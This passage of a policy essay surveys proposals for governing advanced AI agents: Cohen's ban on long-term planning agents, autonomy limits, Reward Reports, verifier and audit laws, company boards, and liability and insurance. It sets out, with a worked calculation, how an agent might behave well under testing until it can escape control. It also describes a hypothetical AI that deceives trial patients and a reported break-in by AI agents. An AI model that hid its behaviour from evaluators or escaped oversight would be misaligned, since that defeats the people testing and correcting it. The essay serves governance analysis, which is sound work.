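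The agent doesn't have to be certain that the opportunity is fake. Suppose that behaving well is worth b to it, a successful escape is worth V, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If it gives the opportunity a probability q of being fake, it tries to escape only when

(1 − q) × V > b, or q < 1 − b/V.

With b = 0.6 and V = 1, it tries only if it thinks the chance of a fake is below 40%. If it also expects better opportunities after its release, behaving well is worth more. With b = 0.9, even a 10% suspicion is enough to keep it on its best behaviour. (The numbers are invented.)

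Cohen warns that researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that they can trick the most advanced agents of the day, but the method would still fail as soon as an agent could tell it was being tested. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, compares such an agent's behavior to how people behave in job interviews and to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. He adds that an agent could behave well until a certain date.

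This is a strong argument against treating a pass as proof of safety, though a failed test would still be very informative. The argument is about behaviour, so it has less force if inspectors can see inside the agent. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes training simple detectors on a network's internal activity to measure how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then set a maximum for each. An agent would find it harder to fake its internal activity than its answers. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the method, and they designed it for agents built on LLMs.

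### The ban and the resources behind it

The core of the proposal is that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The ban applies to building an agent, not only selling it, so it would cover a lab that trains a superlearner in a simulation and never puts it on the market. The EU's rules would probably not cover that lab. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could show that such an agent was safe.

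Regulators must decide which agents are too capable before the agents demonstrate what they can do. Cohen suggests that regulators first list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and kind of training needed to produce them. A regulator would treat any long-term planning agent trained with at least those resources as dangerous.

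Cohen gives training compute as an example of a resource. He calls it a crude measure, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) points out that others can verify it after training.

The threshold in California's law picks out models at the frontier, whereas Cohen wants one below which regulators can be confident that no planning agent is dangerous. Cohen's threshold would therefore probably have to be much lower. Lowering it would affect fewer harmless models than lowering California's would, because the prohibition would apply only to long-term planners, which also means that Evo 2 would be exempt at any threshold.

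A database summary of the *Science* article lists mandatory reporting and controls on production as Cohen and colleagues' main tools. To apply the definition, a regulator would need to know at least how much compute a developer plans to use, what objective the agent will have and how far ahead it will plan. Little of this is public. Kolt helped create an index of 67 AI agents because there was so little public data on how developers build and test them, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI agents pose new governance challenges*.

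The ban would also need penalties that work before an agent is finished, since a fine is useless once the agent has escaped. Regulators would most need the power to stop a training run. Fines based on turnover would be especially weak against new labs. Under the EU's current rules, a company without revenue faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which might not deter one that investors value at $5 billion.

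### Language models that plan

In 2024, Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid". He said they were technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, and that most of their ability came from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training, so it is now much harder to say whether the leading language models are long-term planning agents.

A workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and treats being "agentic" as a matter of degree. A law would therefore have to set a threshold, which could be based on the horizon over which training rewards the agent. With a discount factor γ, this horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.999 gives about 1,000 steps. That is 17 minutes if each step takes a second and nearly three years if each takes a day, so the law would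 have to state the limit in hours or months rather than steps.

Even then, a developer could train a language model on tasks that take a day and sell it to customers who give it year-long goals. If the skills carried over, the model would plan far beyond the legal limit, even though its training stayed within it. The word "designed" leaves another gap, because an agent might acquire a long-term goal by accident, through goal misgeneralisation, and its developer could truthfully say that nobody designed it to have one.

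Cohen expects the ban to stop some agents that would have been harmless. He isn't optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary, but he thinks waiting for one would be too dangerous. Stopping harmless agents was easier to accept when the ban seemed to apply mostly to future systems. A broad version might now prohibit the next products of the largest AI companies, so legislators would be tempted to adopt a narrow one that exempts anything built on a language model. The narrow version would still cover Silver's and Byrnes's systems, but developers could avoid it by adding a language model to an RL agent.

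### Setting the limit

The proposal leaves regulators to define "sufficiently capable". Osogami points out that Cohen and his co-authors don't say how much compute would make an agent dangerous. On the podcast, Cohen gave an enormous range for the safe level, saying it might be 10 to the "20 something" FLOP, or perhaps 10 to the "30 something".

Osogami calls the existing thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arbitrary, and he too objects that they ignore the compute an agent uses while operating. He concedes that nobody yet has a better way to assess existential risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators update their thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

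But updating this threshold would be difficult. A regulator can't check it by building an agent just above the limit and observing it, because the argument about testing applies to that agent too. The regulator would have to rely on expert estimates, while companies with a lot of money at stake argued for a higher threshold.

### Countries without the ban

A company could avoid a national ban by moving to another country. An American ban would not stop the work of Ineffable Intelligence, which is already in London, and the British government has a financial reason not to copy the ban because it has invested in the company.

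Cohen suggests that the US could sign treaties under which other countries adopt similar rules and verify each other's compliance, or could restrict their access to the necessary resources. He would use export controls on hardware where diplomacy seems unlikely to succeed. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the nuclear inspection agency and the non-proliferation treaty as models, and asks how governments could be sure that nobody was doing secret training runs and what would persuade countries to take part.

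Both responses rely on the assumption that dangerous agents need a lot of hardware. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that existing US export controls on chips rely on a similar one.

The amount of hardware needed also falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and each developer can get more performance for the same spending. The developers with the most compute, whom a regulator has the best chance of noticing, would therefore tend to reach a dangerous level first, and others would follow. Suppose a dangerous agent needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a rate invented for illustration. In just under eight years it would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which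 is what Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need from the start.

So controls on resources could delay dangerous agents, perhaps long enough to make progress on safety, but not prevent them permanently. If Byrnes is right, the controls might cause hardly any delay.

### A limit on autonomous actions

Osogami would permit these agents but limit how long they can act without a person. His rule applies regardless of how developers built the agent or how little compute they used.

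In its simplest form, the rule lets an agent take up to T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very little risk. After T actions, the agent must stop or consult a person. Regulators could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message or moving a robot arm, and not steps in the agent's internal reasoning. Actions by agents working together would count towards a joint total.

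A developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An authority would then decide whether to allow deployment, and developers who broke the rules would face penalties. Osogami also suggests building agents to shut down automatically when they reach the limit.

The difficulty is collecting the evidence. If each run has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of n safe runs in a row is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million safe runs, and another three million after each increase in T. Osogami accepts that his rule would slow the growth of autonomy, and says this is intentional.

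But millions of safe runs are weak evidence of safety if the agent is behaving safely only until it gets a longer limit. Cohen's argument about testing applies here too, and the rule would reward an agent for waiting. The number of actions is also an imperfect measure of what an agent can do. An agent that writes and launches one program has arguably taken one or two actions, even if the program then runs for a year. Osogami does not specify which actions should count, and he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance without communicating.

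His rule would probably work best for agents that can't yet outwit the people testing them, including the language-model agents that are hard to classify under Cohen's definition. It would do less about a superlearner in a private simulation, because the authority decides on deployment, not training.

### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a milder rule with no direct restrictions. The developer of an RL system would have to document what the system is built to maximise and why, and keep that document up to date. The paper argues that the main risks of RL come from how designers specify the task, so checking outputs afterwards isn't enough. For example, a video app that maximises viewing time may work exactly as specified and still be bad for its users.

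They group the risky choices into four kinds: how far ahead the system looks, what it gets rewarded for, what information it leaves out, and how it interacts with other learning systems. Here is what a report might contain for a pricing program at a petrol station with one competitor across the road. (The station and its figures are invented.)

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reward | The station's daily profit. What drivers pay counts only through its effect on sales. |
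| Horizon | Tomorrow's profit counts 95% as much as today's. |
| Information | Yesterday's prices at both stations. The program has no data on drivers' incomes or alternatives. |
| Actions | One of 15 prices each day |
| Other learning systems | None at launch. The competitor sets its prices by hand. |
| Expected effect | Margins stay within 5% of last year's. |
| Reasons to update | The competitor installs pricing software, or margins rise by more than 10%. |
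| Update after 14 months | The competitor installed software in month 3. Margins have risen by 28%. The owner is considering a shorter horizon. |

The last row is the most useful because the problem began when the competitor's program started learning too. A report written only at launch would have described a harmless program. The 28% rise matches the German petrol-station study. The report would show that this owner knew about the increase and what could be done about it, though it wouldn't prove that the owners had agreed on prices. Gilbert and his co-authors want outsiders to be able to audit the reports and use them in court.

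Small companies could afford to write Reward Reports, which would work for any system with a reward function. But the reports depend on the developer being honest, and a company that expected to be sued would have a reason to write as little as possible. They would also do little to stop the agent that takes control of the camera in Cohen's thought experiment. Its report could describe an excellent objective, and the agent might already be out of control by the time anyone had a reason to update the report.

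A government could still require Reward Reports before deciding on a ban. A regulator applying Cohen's definition would need to know each agent's objective and horizon, and the reports would already contain both.

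## Licensed verifiers, auditors and company boards

A regulator that wants to ban dangerous planning agents has to work out which agents are dangerous, and few governments employ enough people who can do this. One alternative is to rely on verifiers, independent bodies that check an AI developer or system against a safety standard. The developer they are checking usually pays them.

### Regulatory markets

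Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for oversight in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their proposal has five steps.

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for licences to act as private regulators, and the government licenses several in each field.
3. Every developer must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which.
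4. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations.
5. The government checks whether the clients achieve the outcome, and can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients don't.

Developers want cheap oversight that doesn't delay their products, and private regulators want clients. Clark and Hadfield don't want private regulators to compete on how well they protect the public, because the government is supposed to hold them all to the same outcome. The regulators would therefore compete on price and convenience.

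Competition between private regulators could improve their methods. Suppose one regulator's staff spend 2,000 hours reading an agent's records, and a competitor writes software that finds the same problems in 200 hours. The competitor can charge less without any loss to the public. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Clark and Hadfield's idea, predicts that AI agents will let small teams do much more of this work. It proposes that several private bodies try different approaches to find out which ones succeed.

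But a private regulator can also cut its hours by not looking very hard, and its client has little reason to complain. Suppose leniency attracts a client worth m in profit, and the regulator would lose a licence worth L if the government noticed. If the chance of that is q, leniency pays when

m > q × L.

With m = $2 million and L = $20 million, leniency pays if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

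The government can catch lenient regulators fairly easily if it can measure the outcome. For example, it could compare petrol stations' margins or send DNA synthesis companies test orders for dangerous sequences. Catastrophes are too rare to reveal leniency this way. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident per year under a good regulator and a 2% chance under a lenient one. If each regulator has five clients, the good one has a 61% chance of seeing no serious accidents in ten years, and the lenient one still has a 36% chance. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' work itself, which requires some of the expertise it wanted them to supply.

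Hadfield and Clark acknowledge in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their approach won't work in all circumstances. It looks much better suited to regulating pricing algorithms than superintelligent agents.

### California's SB 813

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency has until January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending a verifier.

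The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A designated verifier must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance.

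SB 813 doesn't set a safety outcome or require any developer to use a verifier. It therefore lacks two essential parts of Clark and Hadfield's model and works more like a quality mark for auditors.

Earlier versions of SB 813 required more of verifiers and offered developers more in return. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes. The bill began as a rule about how long occupational therapists keep patients' records. In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed having the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have needed a plan for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous models, and would have had to withdraw certificates from models that stopped meeting its requirements. The Attorney General could not have modified the plans, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*.

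The first version would have made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated an injured person's claim by showing that its model was certified. The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.

Neither protection survived. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a developer's audit to a standard identified under the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can consider the audit and still find the developer careless.

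The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes verifiers under that version as "effectively super-auditors" who would judge whether a system exceeded the minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The bill Newsom signed did not include the commission or either standard.

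Removing the legal protection was probably good for victims, because developers could otherwise have bought protection from lawsuits by hiring a lenient verifier. But it also removed the main reason to hire a verifier. CIO Dive notes that companies could already pay for independent testing. Using a state-designated verifier may impress customers and help a little in court. But the law firm Cooley (2026) warns that audit findings could become evidence against a developer, which gives developers that expect bad findings good reason not to ask for an audit.

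### The auditor registry

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" must first join a state registry, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. A researcher who independently tests a model for a scientific paper would probably not have to register.

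Registered auditors can't audit their own work or assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must say what they couldn't examine, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access and then advertise a clean result. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

The limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version barred auditors from working for a client for a year after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit, so they can accept one as soon as that work ends.

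### Compulsory audits in Illinois

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a step California leaves voluntary. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 uses the same compute threshold and revenue condition as California's SB 53, so it exempts most developers of non-LLM systems.

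The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. However, the developer may ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. If that framework requires very little testing of agents trained by trial and error, a developer that does very little can still pass the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual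 revenue, so embarrassment over a bad public report may have more effect.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence did not sign. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

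Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem during a training run, months before an annual auditor arrived. Such early notice would be especially useful for a superlearner, which could become dangerous before its developer had anything to sell.

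How useful these evaluators are will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes terms that Anthropic proposed in June for a legal requirement, which are much better than the terms Illinois auditors will get. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, use the developer's most capable models and get reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish concerns about the developer's conduct.

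Amodei also wants the law to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Neither SB 813 nor SB 315 lets an auditor do this. The pledge to host embedded evaluators is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it if the evaluators' findings became inconvenient.

### A trial with polluters in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had long required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

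Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the smoke), but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the choice of firms doesn't fully explain the difference. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

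The American laws have adopted few of these changes.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The developer | Usually the developer |
| How is pay set? | By negotiation | Flat fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Can't depend on the result | Can't depend on the result |
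| Must anyone repeat the tests? | No | Yes, at some factories | No | No |

Both states ban payment that depends on the result, but an auditor in Illinois still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. A state could fix this by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each one helped. Emissions are also easier to check than AI safety, because a second technician can measure the same chimney. A second team could repeat a behavioural test on an AI agent, but both teams would get the wrong answer if the agent recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

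### Trusts and boards

A company's board can cancel a training run or a release, which the auditors in these laws can't do. But boards usually answer to investors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give some power over their boards to people with a duty other than serving investors.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed this so that they would eventually elect a majority. That majority could replace the chief executive or refuse to release a model. The trustees can't stop a release themselves, so they depend on the directors they elected to do it. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

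The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has more direct power. Under the restructuring of October 2025, it appoints and can remove the OpenAI company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, and much of its wealth is OpenAI stock, so halting an important product could cost the foundation a lot of money.

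OpenAI's history shows that a board with formal power may still be unable to make its decisions hold in a crisis. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A board that halted a profitable model might face the same threat, and no board can stop a competitor from building a similar one.

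These arrangements have an advantage for non-LLM systems, because a board's powers don't depend on how a model works or how much compute it used. A twenty-person lab could set up a similar trust at its founding, before it has many investors who might object.

### Can LLM testers judge other systems?

Auditors were examining algorithms long before LLMs existed. The Assembly committee's analysis describes an airline booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that it listed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The company's president said this was why the company had built the system. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed this.

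In both cases, outsiders could see the problem in the system's ordinary outputs. Other non-LLM systems need different tests and different people to run them.

| System | What a verifier could check | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing algorithm | Whether it keeps prices high in a simulated market with unfamiliar competitors | Economics |
| Evo 2 | Whether fine-tuning restores abilities that its developers tried to leave out | Virology and biosecurity |
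| LeCun's planner | Whether it can find dangerous plans that its world model rates as safe | Robotics and control engineering |
| Silver's superlearner | What it gets rewarded for, how far ahead it plans and what it can affect during training | Reinforcement learning |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Its reward function and what its critic has learned to prefer | Unclear, because nobody has built one |

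A team that mainly tests chatbots would be poorly qualified for most of this work. AB 1405 rightly requires audit teams to have any specialised expertise the subject demands, but licensed accountants can satisfy this rule by following their own profession's standards. Illinois asks for experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, and for now most of those experts work on LLMs.

California's two new laws define AI broadly enough to include all five systems. The state could designate a verifier that specialises in biological models or robots, and the working groups that SB 813 requires could advise on what that verifier should know.

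Finding customers would be harder. The developers that must buy audits in Illinois make LLMs, so most verifiers will hire people who understand LLMs. A specialist in superlearners might have only two or three possible clients and would be reluctant to upset any of them. A small lab also has less money for an audit, and neither state requires it to get one. Public funding could support specialist verifiers before there was a market for them, and assigning verifiers to labs at random would make them less dependent on any one client.

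## Liability and insurance for catastrophic harm

Verifiers have to understand a system before it does any damage, whereas courts can wait until it has. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, also applies as easily to a planner or a DNA model as to a chatbot. A developer that cares only about money takes a precaution when

cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of an accident × damages.

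Suppose extra testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It saves $5 million in expected damages, so the developer pays for it. If victims could recover only a fifth of their losses, the saving would be $1 million and the developer would skip the testing. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section's worked examples.)

### Negligence and strict liability

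In most American accident cases, victims have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, expects this to be extremely difficult with advanced AI, because victims would have to identify a reasonable step, other than not building the system, that would have prevented the injury (*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, 2024).

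An unfamiliar architecture makes negligence harder to prove. A court can compare one LLM developer's testing with its competitors' testing. But if only one company has trained a superlearner, there is no customary standard of care, and the victim's experts would have to devise one.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of where this rule applies. US courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when everyone takes reasonable care. Courts could extend the rule to AI that developers can't predict or control. Training a superlearner might qualify more easily than running a chatbot, because hardly anyone trains one.

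Strict liability, unlike negligence, also gives a developer a reason to cancel a project that no precaution can make safe, even if the developer has met the standard of care.

### Weil's punitive damages

Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, and after the worst ones there might be no courts. Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies for the risk of such disasters before they happen, using punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

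*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system running a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer presumably thought the system was aligned, and a system with the same flaw but broader goals might have done far more damage.

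Suppose that releasing the system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

$10 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $10 million.

If one release in a thousand leads to a smaller accident that victims can sue over, the developer pays nothing in the other 999 cases. Each accident must therefore carry

$10 million ÷ 1/1,000 = $10 billion.

Weil's formula sets each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

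S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected loss from disasters that nobody could compensate, here $10 million. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the disaster. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of the disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce the disaster risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

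Suppose the trial system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring patients through deception and the same chance of injuring them through typing errors. Either accident would do $5 million of harm, so the total expected harm, C_T, is $10,000. If E_P is 1 for deception and 0.2 for typing errors, the punitive damages are about $8.3 billion for deception and $1.7 billion for typing errors, so the developer gains most by fixing whatever makes the system deceive people.

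Making small accidents rarer doesn't reduce the punitive damages a developer can expect to pay, because the damages for each remaining accident rise. The developer has to reduce N or eliminate the small accidents completely. Weil accepts that the second option is a problem, since a company might suppress the small accidents that serve as warnings without making a disaster much less likely.

Weil's post is imprecise about C_T and suggests that courts could estimate the harm the system has actually done. In the example with a single kind of accident, this would reduce the award from $10 billion to $10 million and make the deterrent a thousand times too weak.

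The proposal also requires changes to the law. American courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, warns that such awards may violate the constitutional right to due process.

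### Developers that can't pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that does $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up's expected loss is only $50,000 because it can't lose more than its assets. If $1 million of testing would halve the chance of the accident, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the start-up only $25,000, so the start-up won't do it.

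In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all survive a $20 billion liability but that smaller AI start-ups probably couldn't. Much of a start-up's value lies in its ideas and staff, which victims can't easily turn into money. Ineffable Intelligence's $5 billion valuation might disappear after a serious accident.

Compulsory insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium that the developer must pay now. If the start-up had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $10 million plus the insurer's costs. Halving the risk would save about $5 million, enough to justify the cost of the testing. Because an outsider sets the premium, it may also restrain developers who are too optimistic about the risks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful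 developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks.

Weil would require insurance for training as well as deployment, with coverage that rises with the system's dangerous capabilities. A lab that wanted to train a superlearner in a simulation would first have to convince an insurer to cover the training, even if the lab never planned to sell anything.

Insurance encourages safety only if insurers can distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If both pay the same premium, developers save no money on insurance by testing, and insurance may even increase the risk because the insurer now bears the loss. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, found that this is roughly what happened with cyber insurance. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, not on their clients' security, according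 to the summary of the study in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Boddy and Joseph suggest basing premiums on how much agency their detectors find inside a system, but they designed those detectors for LLMs.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks one specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers it covers, would do better than many competing ones. No rival could undercut it, and it could pay for safety research without competitors benefiting for free.

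### Disasters without a warning

In the comments on his summary, Weil concedes that his proposal wouldn't work very well if developers expected small accidents to be rare. If the accident in the example were as rare as the disaster, the damages for it would have to be $10 trillion. Cohen's argument suggests that a capable planning agent might give no warning, because it has a reason to behave well until it can escape control. Byrnes's brain-like AGI might become superintelligent before there was a product that could injure anyone. Ordinary insurance doesn't solve this, because insurers have no more reason than developers to worry about a disaster after which nobody can make a claim.

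LLM agents have already caused the kind of warning incident Weil has in mind. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed. The damage was limited, but a jury applying Weil's formula would also consider the harm that the same behaviour could have caused.

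Victims also have to know whom to sue. Weil expects many AI harms to be traceable to a particular system, unlike harm from greenhouse gases. This seems right for a robot or an agent running on its developer's servers. It is doubtful for Evo 2, because someone could design a virus on a private copy and leave no record of which model they used. If investigators did identify the model, its developers would argue that the criminal who used it caused the harm.

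Then a jury has to put a number on N. Weil suggests that experts list the ways in which the system could cause a catastrophe and calculate for each

chance that it is able to × chance that it would if able × harm.

The sum is a minimum because the list may be incomplete. The experts would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer trained or released the system, without counting the later accident as evidence. They have some relevant tests for LLMs but far fewer for a superlearner. A jury that put the odds at one in 100,000 would award $100 billion, while a jury that put them at one in 10 million would award $1 billion.

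Trout expects awards this erratic to give developers little guidance, and suggests that they might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety work. Weil replies, in an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the size of that risk. That's true, but many policies need only a rough estimate, whereas a tenfold error in the estimate used to set an award changes the award tenfold. These difficulties favour the view that courts should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives, which Weil (2024) rejects in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

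Trout proposes that the government instead charge a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. To encourage honesty, the experts would be paid more for answers that were more common than other respondents had predicted. The fee wouldn't depend on a warning accident, but it would apply only above a threshold of "effective compute", which is FLOP multiplied by a factor for the algorithm's efficiency. A large enough factor could put Byrnes's AGI above the threshold, if officials knew about the new algorithm.

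### The nuclear precedent

Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory AI insurance modelled on nuclear power. In the US, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the owners of nuclear plants must pay after an accident and divides the funding into layers. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, paying an equal amount per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or roughly $15 billion. The commission puts the total available at more than $16 billion.

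Trout wants a similar scheme for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophic accidents, whether or not they were careful, up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves. Without a cap, insurance premiums would be prohibitive. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, though supporters of Cohen's ban might welcome developers doing less. A $200 billion cap would cover only 2% of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster.

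The shared layer gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety. The nuclear industry also has its own inspection body, which once took ignored warnings to a utility's board and the regulator and helped get the chief executive fired. The government's own fees did much less for safety because they were based on a plant's maximum power output, so an owner couldn't reduce them by running the plant more carefully.

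Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a shared pool for AI, in which other AI companies would cover damages that one company couldn't pay. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, perhaps estimated from its compute and its revenue from AI. That formula suits LLM companies, but a lab with an efficient new algorithm and no sales would pay almost nothing, no matter how dangerous its work was. Lawfare's article on the same proposal warns that rules based on model size may miss new architectures.

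CSIS points out that regulators know where every reactor is and that a reactor accident is a single local event, whereas a fault in a popular LLM could hurt thousands of businesses at once. A superlearner on one company's rented chips is more like a reactor in this respect, but a brain-like AGI on ten chips would be much harder to find.

### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

CSIS cites an October 2025 report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of another AI insurer told *The Wall Street Journal*, the article's source, that cover worth billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout estimates that insurers provide at most about $20 billion of cover to any one company in any industry.

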